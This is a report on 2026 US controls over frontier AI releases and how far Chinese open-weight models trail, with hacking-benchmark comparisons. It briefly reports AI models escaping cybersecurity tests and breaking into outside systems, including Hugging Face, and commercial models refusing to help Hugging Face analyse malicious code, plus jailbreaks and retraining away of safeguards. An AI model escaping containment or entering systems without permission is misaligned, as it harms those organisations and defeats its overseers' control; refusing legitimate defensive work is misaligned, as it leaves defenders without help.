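# US Release Controls on Frontier AI Models and Competition from Chinese Open-Weight Models

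## Release controls, open weights and the claim that they cannot coexist

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In June 2026 the US government began to delay or limit the release of American frontier models, mainly because it feared what hackers could do with them. Chinese companies kept publishing strong models as files that anyone can download. By the end of the month, commentators were arguing that the two practices could not coexist for long and that one government or the other would have to give way. OpenAI had already held back a model in February 2019, without any government asking it to, when it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing malicious uses, and released it in stages over the next nine months.

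### Weights, and who holds them

A language model is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights. Setting them through training is expensive. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes weights as the parameters that determine how a model prioritises different parts of its input, and so how it behaves. Anyone with the file and suitable computers can run and alter the model.

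OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of their best models, so these are called closed models. Customers get hosted access, which means they send requests through a website, an app or a programming interface, and the company runs the model on its own machines and returns only the answer. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. People often call such models "open source", but Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves that term for releases that also include the training data and code, so that others can study or repeat the whole process. The difference hardly matters for release controls, since the weights alone are enough to run and change a model.

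Not everyone who can download an open-weight model can run it. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that some of these models fit on a personal device and others need specialised hardware. The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI unveiled its very large Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026, first as a hosted service, and three days later stopped taking new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity. Scientific American reported that it still planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Most people would still use a model of that size on someone else's servers, but publishing the weights would let organisations other than Moonshot host it.

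A company that hosts a model can log its customers' requests, look for signs of misuse and close accounts. Nobody can monitor a downloaded model this way, since it runs on the user's own machines and need not send anything back to its developer. Even counting the users is hard. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the spread of Chinese open-weight models from download counts and similar indicators because no central source has complete data.

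A host can also switch the model off. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

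The two kinds of access differ most in their safeguards. A hosted model has refusals trained into its weights, plus whatever filters and account checks the company runs on its servers. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without those filters and checks, and can train the refusals away. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* notes that if a developer has taught an open-weight model not to hack, anybody can retrain it to hack. Özcan and colleagues say such retraining takes little money or effort, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken a model's safeguards by accident while adapting it for a harmless purpose.

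Safeguards on hosted models fail too. The government restricted Fable 5 because of a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's refusals, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. But because Anthropic still ran the model, it could fix the problem for everyone at once. Strict safeguards also hinder defenders. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Hugging Face first turned to commercial American models to investigate, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead, Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*.

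Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Every copy of the weights works without the original, so deleting them from the developer's page does not affect people who already have them. A recall would also have to find every model adapted from the original. In September 2025, models built on Chinese ones made up 63% of all new adapted models on Hugging Face, by the count that Meinhardt and colleagues cite. Licence terms do not make up for the inability to recall a model. Meta's licence forbade military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway. So a release gate, meaning any rule or official request that makes a release wait for testing or permission, can hold back weights only before publication, whereas a government can still restrict a hosted model after release.

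### The governments and the companies

- The US Commerce Department, under Secretary Howard Lutnick, administers most American export controls on commercial technology and issued the June directive to Anthropic.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within the Commerce Department, is the US government's main tester of AI models. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before that model's wide release in July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).
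- China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) was reportedly leading talks with Chinese companies in mid-2026 about limiting foreign access to their most advanced models.
- OpenAI makes the GPT models and Anthropic makes the Claude models. In July 2026 the two were competing for the most powerful model while Meta and SpaceXAI tried to catch up, by the account in Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Google is the other large American developer.
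- DeepSeek is a start-up in Hangzhou. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, alarmed investors so much that the chipmaker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history.
- Alibaba, the Chinese technology giant, publishes the Qwen models, which in September 2025 overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family on Hugging Face.
- Moonshot AI, a start-up, makes the Kimi models.
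- Z.ai, a start-up formerly called Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models.

Hedlin listed GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 as the capable open-weight models of September 2026. Each comes from a different Chinese company.

### The claim of June 2026

On 25 June 2026 reporters learned that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. In response, the AI commentator Andrew Curran wrote a series of posts setting out the strongest form of the claim that release controls and open weights cannot coexist. Zvi Mowshowitz's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* quotes the posts at length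 and answers them.

Curran began by denying that the policy was a pause or a victory for safety, since it slows how fast laboratories can release models but not how fast they train them. He estimated that Chinese models were roughly nine months behind. If every American frontier release now went through a slow, staggered rollout, he argued, Chinese developers would start closing that gap at once. Users would eventually have open models as good as or better than anything American companies could sell them, and those companies' business would collapse. Curran reasoned that the US government would not allow this, so either China would have to agree to the same staggered schedule, which he thought unlikely, or the US would have to restrict or ban Chinese models. He expected this to take nine months at most and "probably a lot less". The writer Ramez Naam made much the same argument around the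 same time.

The established press carried a milder version. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) warned that American laboratories could face a government speed limit while their Chinese rivals did not. The article quoted David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, who said of the president's pro-innovation strategy, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) wrote that the restrictions threatened to slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. These are warnings about competition, whereas Curran predicted an either-or outcome within nine months of late June 2026, or by late March 2027.

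### Four claims in one

The argument packs together four claims, and some could hold while others fail.

1. The gap closes. Delays to American releases let Chinese open-weight models catch up with what the public can use.
2. The safety gain disappears. People who cannot get a dangerous capability from a withheld American model get it from a Chinese one.
3. American firms and alliances suffer. Companies lose revenue, and customers and friendly governments turn to Chinese models.
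4. Politics forces a change. Washington restricts Chinese models, or China adopts the same release schedule.

Curran expected the gap between American laboratories' internal models and their released ones to widen, and the gap between released American models and Chinese ones to shrink. Mowshowitz accepted the nine-month figure for the American public lead but not that the lead would keep shrinking. He replied that if each release takes two months longer, the lead falls from nine months to seven and stays there, because OpenAI keeps building the next model on the same schedule. Curran's premise that the policy doesn't affect training supports this argument. For the gap to keep closing, the delays would have to keep getting longer or slow development, perhaps by reducing the laboratories' revenue. Any estimate of the policy's effect also has to subtract the change that would have happened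 without it, and forecasts of that change differ. Hedlin sees the gap narrowing anyway, whereas Lambert, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, expected the best open-weight models to fall further behind.

Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Hall interviewed, argues that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable capabilities from malicious actors elsewhere. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, says much the same to LaMattina in *How Frontier AI Models Reshape US-China Tech Race*. The safety gain therefore depends on when a substitute becomes available. If the nearest Chinese substitute is some months away, holding a model back for a few weeks keeps the capability from most attackers for those weeks, but holding it back for longer than the lag gains nothing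 further. Lambert calls a delay of 6 to 18 months between closed and open models a "total blessing" for this sort of reason. If a substitute already exists, holding the model back gains nothing. The evidence conflicts on hacking ability, the capability that prompted the restrictions. Axios reported in June that two security evaluations showed Chinese systems level with the best American ones, while Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months.

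The commercial worry has the clearest mechanism behind it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, explained it in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced on 26 June. A laboratory recovers much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors arrive and margins shrink, so every week of delay shortens its most profitable period. Ball added that investors in data centres are counting on a worldwide market. By July he was OpenAI's head of strategic futures, so he has a stake in the question and may have had one when he wrote the passage. But the damage depends on how long a release is held, and GPT-5.6 went on wide release on 9 July, two weeks after the news of the request.

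Unreliable access may do more harm than slow access. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, described the Fable 5 shutdown as an opening for Z.ai abroad. According to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), Chinese models can win over other countries without beating OpenAI's or Anthropic's if they are useful, available and widely adopted, while Washington is deciding on access to American models as it goes along. Thompson (2026), in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, however, expects the frontier laboratories to be fine and thinks the US should worry instead about enabling open models of its own.

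Curran's political prediction is the easiest to check, and so far neither of his outcomes has happened in the form he described. As of mid-October 2026, Washington had issued no general ban on Chinese open-weight models, though *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) lists narrower steps such as bans on government procurement. Mowshowitz had doubted that the US would ban the models merely for being too good. He thought fear of hidden backdoors or a wish to protect American companies was a likelier motive. China may restrict its models without agreeing to anything. In July, Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) described MOFCOM talks about Beijing setting its own limits, and Trivium thought Beijing wanted the kind of control over releases that Washington already had. Curran also left out a third way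 to end the mismatch. The US could shorten or drop its delays, as Sacks was urging.

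## How the US government came to control releases

The US release controls consist of four measures that the Trump administration introduced between June and September 2026: a directive to Anthropic, a request to OpenAI, and a later framework and accord that companies joined voluntarily. Only the directive had legal force.

| Measure | Binding? | What the company provides | Who tests | How long it takes | What the government can refuse |
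|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive to Anthropic, 12 June | Yes | An application for an export licence | CAISI tested the safeguards | No limit; 18 days in the event | A licence, and with it access for any foreign person |
| Request to OpenAI, about 25 June | No | A preview of the models and the names of the first customers | CAISI | No limit; 13 days in the event | Individual early customers, by the account of OpenAI's chief executive |
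| 30-day framework, agreed 4 August | No | Access to an unreleased model | The National Security Agency rates hacking ability; the full list of testers is not public | Up to 30 days before outside partners get the model | Nothing, on the published terms |
| White House Accord, 29 September | No | Nothing to the government | The company's own team and an auditor it hires | No waiting period | Nothing |

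The government began testing unreleased models earlier. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce agency that houses CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not cover other frontier developers or provide for public reporting of the results.

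In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview alarmed officials because it was so good at finding flaws in software. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Axios reported that infighting over how restrictive and how mandatory testing should be had delayed the order for weeks. The signed order provided for the government to have up to 30 days with a new model, compared with 90 in an unsigned draft, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Agencies had until 1 August to design the process, so when Anthropic and OpenAI released very capable models in June, there was no agreed procedure for testing them.

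### The directive to Anthropic

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking.

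The directive was an "is-informed letter", which the department uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department need not write a general rule first, and this letter took effect at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the letter at the time. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives two legal grounds for the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence services in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

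The licence requirement applied to every foreign person, including citizens of allied countries, foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans could lawfully have kept using the two models, but Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

Mayer Brown found little precedent for this. The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also held, in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, that letting someone use cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies had relied on those opinions for years, and the department still had them on its website. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the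 department does not already have it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that it went beyond what the statute allows.

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily, which suggests that the government requested the withdrawal before ordering it.

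The seriousness of Amazon's finding is in dispute. Press reports summarised by Mayer Brown describe a bypass that unlocked the model's unrestricted hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the finding was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports tests in which several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If the result is right, an attacker could have got everything in the Amazon report from a Chinese model despite the directive. But officials may have worried less about these particular vulnerabilities than about what a better bypass would unlock. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so attackers could not have got equal capability from another model.

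Anthropic also objected to the procedure. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to such techniques, so applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. It wanted Congress to set out the government's power to block releases in a statute, with a transparent process and technical grounds, but did not object to the power itself.

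The government lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. By Bove's count, this restored access for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The letter left Fable 5 restricted. On 30 June the Commerce Department ended the directive altogether, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic was then still negotiating with the government to restore Mythos 5 to the rest of its Glasswing partners, some of them abroad.

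Between the two dates, Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The company then promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, provide staff to work with government testers, report serious bypasses quickly and share some of its computing capacity for joint research. There was no published test that Anthropic had to pass, so the length of the suspension depended on how quickly the two sides agreed.

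### The request to OpenAI

While Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were off the market, OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House's science and technology policy office asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke to Lutnick on 24 June, and Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

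OpenAI began the preview on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic. About 20 companies took part, with the government's approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* described the government's role more mildly, saying that the company had told the government which partners were taking part and was limiting the preview at the government's request. But according to Quartz (2026), Altman had told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

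The limit covered the whole GPT-5.6 series, not only Sol, its strongest model. Terra, the mid-range version, was about as good as GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, and cost half as much. Holding Terra back probably did little to keep new capabilities from anyone, but it denied customers a cheaper model.

In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI put it below the "Critical" level for hacking in its internal risk framework. But it said such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model, and gave that uncertainty as one reason for a phased release. OpenAI might therefore have staged the launch to some extent without government involvement, so the 13 days between the preview and general release on 9 July are an upper estimate of the delay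 the government caused after the preview began.

OpenAI may have had less freedom to refuse than the word "request" implies. A White House official told Axios in July that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release, citing the June executive order as a bar on mandatory licensing. The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is narrower. Section 3(c) provides only that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including export control, which the Commerce Department had used against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order. OpenAI could legally have refused, but its main competitor's best models were offline by government order at the time.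 The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress might examine how the Anthropic case affects companies' willingness to comply with the voluntary process.

### Hosted models as something to rely on

The June directive cut off existing users of Fable 5 because customers of a hosted model have no copy of their own. Anthropic said these users numbered in the hundreds of millions. Critics objected that it is unwise to build a business on a product the government can switch off without warning. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that developers and their customers were concerned about the government's willingness to intervene. Bove thought the risk of another shutdown could hurt Anthropic's planned stock market listing.

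The milder measures drew similar but milder complaints. OpenAI wrote that government control of access should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those defending computer systems. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by the lawyers Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, describes the 30-day review as a new "dependency risk" for companies that use frontier models without building them. These concerns do not depend on any customers or allied governments having left.

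Defenders of the release controls can reply with Mowshowitz's point that they slow release, not training. This is a fair defense in the case of GPT-5.6, because businesses waiting for it still had GPT-5.5 and got the better model within two weeks of the preview. The argument is weak for Fable 5, since a customer who loses a working model overnight gains little from the next one being on schedule.

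The premise is not entirely true of the directive either. Anthropic's foreign employees also needed a licence to use the new models, and they had no access to Mythos 5 for two weeks. Mayer Brown warned that a broad reading of the letter could require licences for foreign staff who develop or maintain AI infrastructure, even inside the United States. Anthropic probably lost little research time in two weeks, but a long-lasting order of the same kind could slow development of the next model as well as sales of the current one.

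### The 30-day framework

Executive Order 14409 set out the voluntary review in outline:

1. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability.
2. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The order provides for confidentiality and the protection of intellectual property during this time.
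3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who get the model early, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

A related part of the order directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The trusted-partner stage therefore gives defenders a head start. The benchmark concerns only hacking, so another danger, such as a model's knowledge of biology, would not make it "covered".

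The 30 days end when trusted partners receive the model, although Hayes and colleagues describe the window as a review before public release. The order does not limit how long the partner stage may last. If the government used all 30 days and the partner stage then took as long as it did for GPT-5.6, the public would wait about six weeks. The hold period, the time between a model being ready and its general release, could also be much shorter than the 30 days of government access, because developers already test their models for weeks before launch and the government can test at the same time. For example, Anthropic had government testers probe Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release on 9 June.

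The developer can decline at each step, and the order gives officials no power to block a release if they dislike what they find. The Congressional Research Service warned that a major developer might stay out, the criteria might cover too few models, or the review might be too short to find a problem. It also pointed out that a government store of details about unreleased models would be an attractive target for hackers.

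Officials presented the finished framework to companies at the White House on 4 August, three days after the order's deadline. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended, and that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Microsoft also attended. The administration decided not to publish the framework, so outsiders do not know which models it covers, what its thresholds are or who the trusted partners are.

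The secrecy could limit participation. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that people in the industry feared companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. In a 9 September coalition letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), campaigners urged Trump to release the framework. There is a case for keeping the benchmark itself secret, because a developer could train a model to do badly on questions it had seen in advance. That reason does not apply to the categories of model covered, the length of each stage or how a company might contest a decision.

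### Open-weight and Chinese models

American open-weight models appear to be eligible for the review. The executive order defines a "covered" model by how well it hacks and does not distinguish between models that a company hosts and those it publishes. The disclaimer in section 3(c) also mentions the "publication" of models alongside their release and distribution. Participation is voluntary for developers of both open-weight and closed models. The detailed terms are in an unpublished framework, which might contain an exemption or a special procedure for open weights.

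The review would also work differently for an open-weight model. The government could test the model before publication, and trusted partners could use it early through a hosted service while the weights stayed private. But nobody can recall published weights, so officials who found a problem on day 31 would have no equivalent of the June directive. Any useful check has to happen before publication, and the developer decides whether to submit to one.

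The June directive covered only foreigners' access to two closed models from one company. Mayer Brown notes that a January 2025 rule extended export controls to model weights, but the Trump administration has a policy of not enforcing it. The firm suggests that the Commerce Department could instead publish a control based on the technical features that worry it. Companies would then know in advance which models needed a licence.

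The order refers to "AI developers", so a Chinese company could in theory volunteer. It would have to show an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency, under an order that also aims to protect American intellectual property from "adversaries", and it would get little in return. Press reports name no Chinese developer among the companies at the August meeting. In practice, the release controls therefore apply to American companies, and every model delayed or withdrawn under them so far has been a hosted one. Proposals to restrict Chinese models rest on other laws.

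### The Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to use the name "Super Intelligence" for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. The White House's later statements list Musk's company as SpaceX. Microsoft, which had attended the August meeting, did not sign, and neither did Amazon, whose researchers' report had prompted the June directive.

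The two-page document deals with how companies supervise their models, both during training and after release. Each company should:

- run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons;
- have an internal team check that those controls work;
- bring in an independent outside auditor to check them again;
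- give an independent committee of its board the job of receiving the reports and seeing that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also committed to ensuring that their models do not break into technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects this wording with incidents the signatories had disclosed. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got out of a test onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar escapes. In June the government had worried mainly about what hackers might do with a model, but by September it was also worried about what a model might do during testing, a risk that delaying the release does not reduce.

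The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves, though the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The description of the controls would fit both open-weight and closed models, and Meta has published many open-weight models, but a developer can run such monitoring only until it publishes the weights.

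To run its AI policy Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. He announced on 4 October that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would head it, Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported. On 3 December its members met the six companies and agreed the first dates for putting the Accord into practice. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them from the White House statement:

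- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, quotes the same statement and says the controls are meant to keep models from getting into digital systems "in unexpected ways". The pledges remain voluntary, Stan notes, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor who finds a fault will report it to a committee of the company's own board. Under the reported terms, neither the auditor nor the government can hold a model back while the company fixes the fault.

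## How far Chinese open-weight models trail, and what a delay changes

The general release of GPT-5.6 came after a 13-day wait, and the framework agreed in August gives government testers up to 30 days with a new model. Whether waits of that length help Chinese developers depends on the capability lag, the number of months an open-weight model takes to match the best closed model's measured level. In the second half of 2026, estimates of the lag for the best Chinese open-weight models ranged from about two to about seven months, with the shorter estimates coming from public indexes of general ability and the longer ones from hacking tests and unpublished tests.

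### Counting the months

The usual way to measure the lag is to take an open-weight model's score, find the first closed model that scored at least as well, and count the time between the two releases. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* using the Progress Index, a scale on which the testing company Artificial Analysis compares models from different years. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 64 days earlier, so K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. A lag counted on the day of writing keeps growing until the next strong open release, so it will usually be longer than a lag counted at release.

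By the same method, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out and DeepSeek's R1 was 130. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December, so the Chinese lag is also the lag of open-weight models in general. Ergo matched Claude Fable 5, which went on sale on 9 June and was offline for 18 days soon afterwards. The method counts from a closed model's first release, so Ergo's lag includes those 18 days, and a government can withdraw a model from everyone without changing the published figure.

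CAISI, the US government's testing office, pools many tests into one scale. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, it borrowed a method from exam design called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimated models' abilities and tasks' difficulties together, using results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time, and 200 extra points of ability roughly triple the odds of solving it. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had more than ten times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored about the same as GPT-5, which was about eight months older.

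In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI, using its own pooled index of general ability, put the average lag since January at four months. Its table of scores shows that this figure is imprecise. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6. That was above GPT-5, then eight months old, and below Gemini 3 Pro, then five months old. But the error range on K2.6's score, 148.4 to 159.3, includes the scores of both those models and of GPT-5.5, released three days after K2.6. Every score uses the same benchmarks, so the errors are probably correlated to some extent, which makes the lag less uncertain than this range suggests. Still, a one-month difference between two estimates means little.

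### The lag in hacking

Fear of hackers prompted the release controls, so the lag in hacking ability matters most for judging them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured that lag in two ways in July 2026. One test, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, used 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for a technically minded beginner to those for someone with ten years' experience in security. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that the model matched Opus 4.6 at hacking.

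AISI's other test used simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One, called The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. AISI based its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag on both tests. It trusts the short tasks more because it has far more of them. A model can also stall in a simulated network because it loses track of a long plan, even if it could carry out the next hacking step.

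In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that the newer GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier on the hacking version of Epoch's index. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) counts those months back from October, which may be why GLM-5.3 looks like a step backwards from GLM-5.2. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 by mid-August, so its lag at release may have been nearer four or five months, which would agree with AISI.

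AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July, before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how far K3 trailed the best American models in test scores, but doesn't give the lag in months. In ExploitBench, a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 did not achieve the most severe result, the ability to run any code on the victim's machine, on any of the flaws, while the best American models achieved it on 20 on average. On The Last Ones, a multi-step attack, K3 averaged 17 steps against 28.5 for the best American models, but completed the attack in one of ten attempts. K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, and they call the results preliminary.

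A lag measured in months does not show how unevenly the frontier itself advances. AISI saw some of its largest jumps ever in April 2026, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and from GPT-5.5, and warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Amodei has an interest in the answer, but his estimate is compatible with AISI's, because a developer can be four months behind the models of February and considerably further behind those of April.

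### Why the estimates disagree

The choice of test can change a model's measured lag by half a year. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses another Artificial Analysis scale, the Intelligence Index, and finds DeepSeek V4 Pro only 2.2 months behind.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model at the same level | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
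| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Intelligence Index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, simulated network | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
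| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Some of the spread comes from saturated tests, on which every good model gets nearly full marks. GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 both scored between 95% and 100% on each of the three sets of school mathematics competition problems that CAISI used. On PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. R Street's *Model Panic* puts GLM-5.2 within one percentage point of the leading American models, which is roughly true in mathematics, but the gap with GPT-5.5 on PortBench is 36 points. The research firm SemiAnalysis deals with saturation by splitting the history of open models into eras and comparing models on the benchmarks that mattered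 in each.

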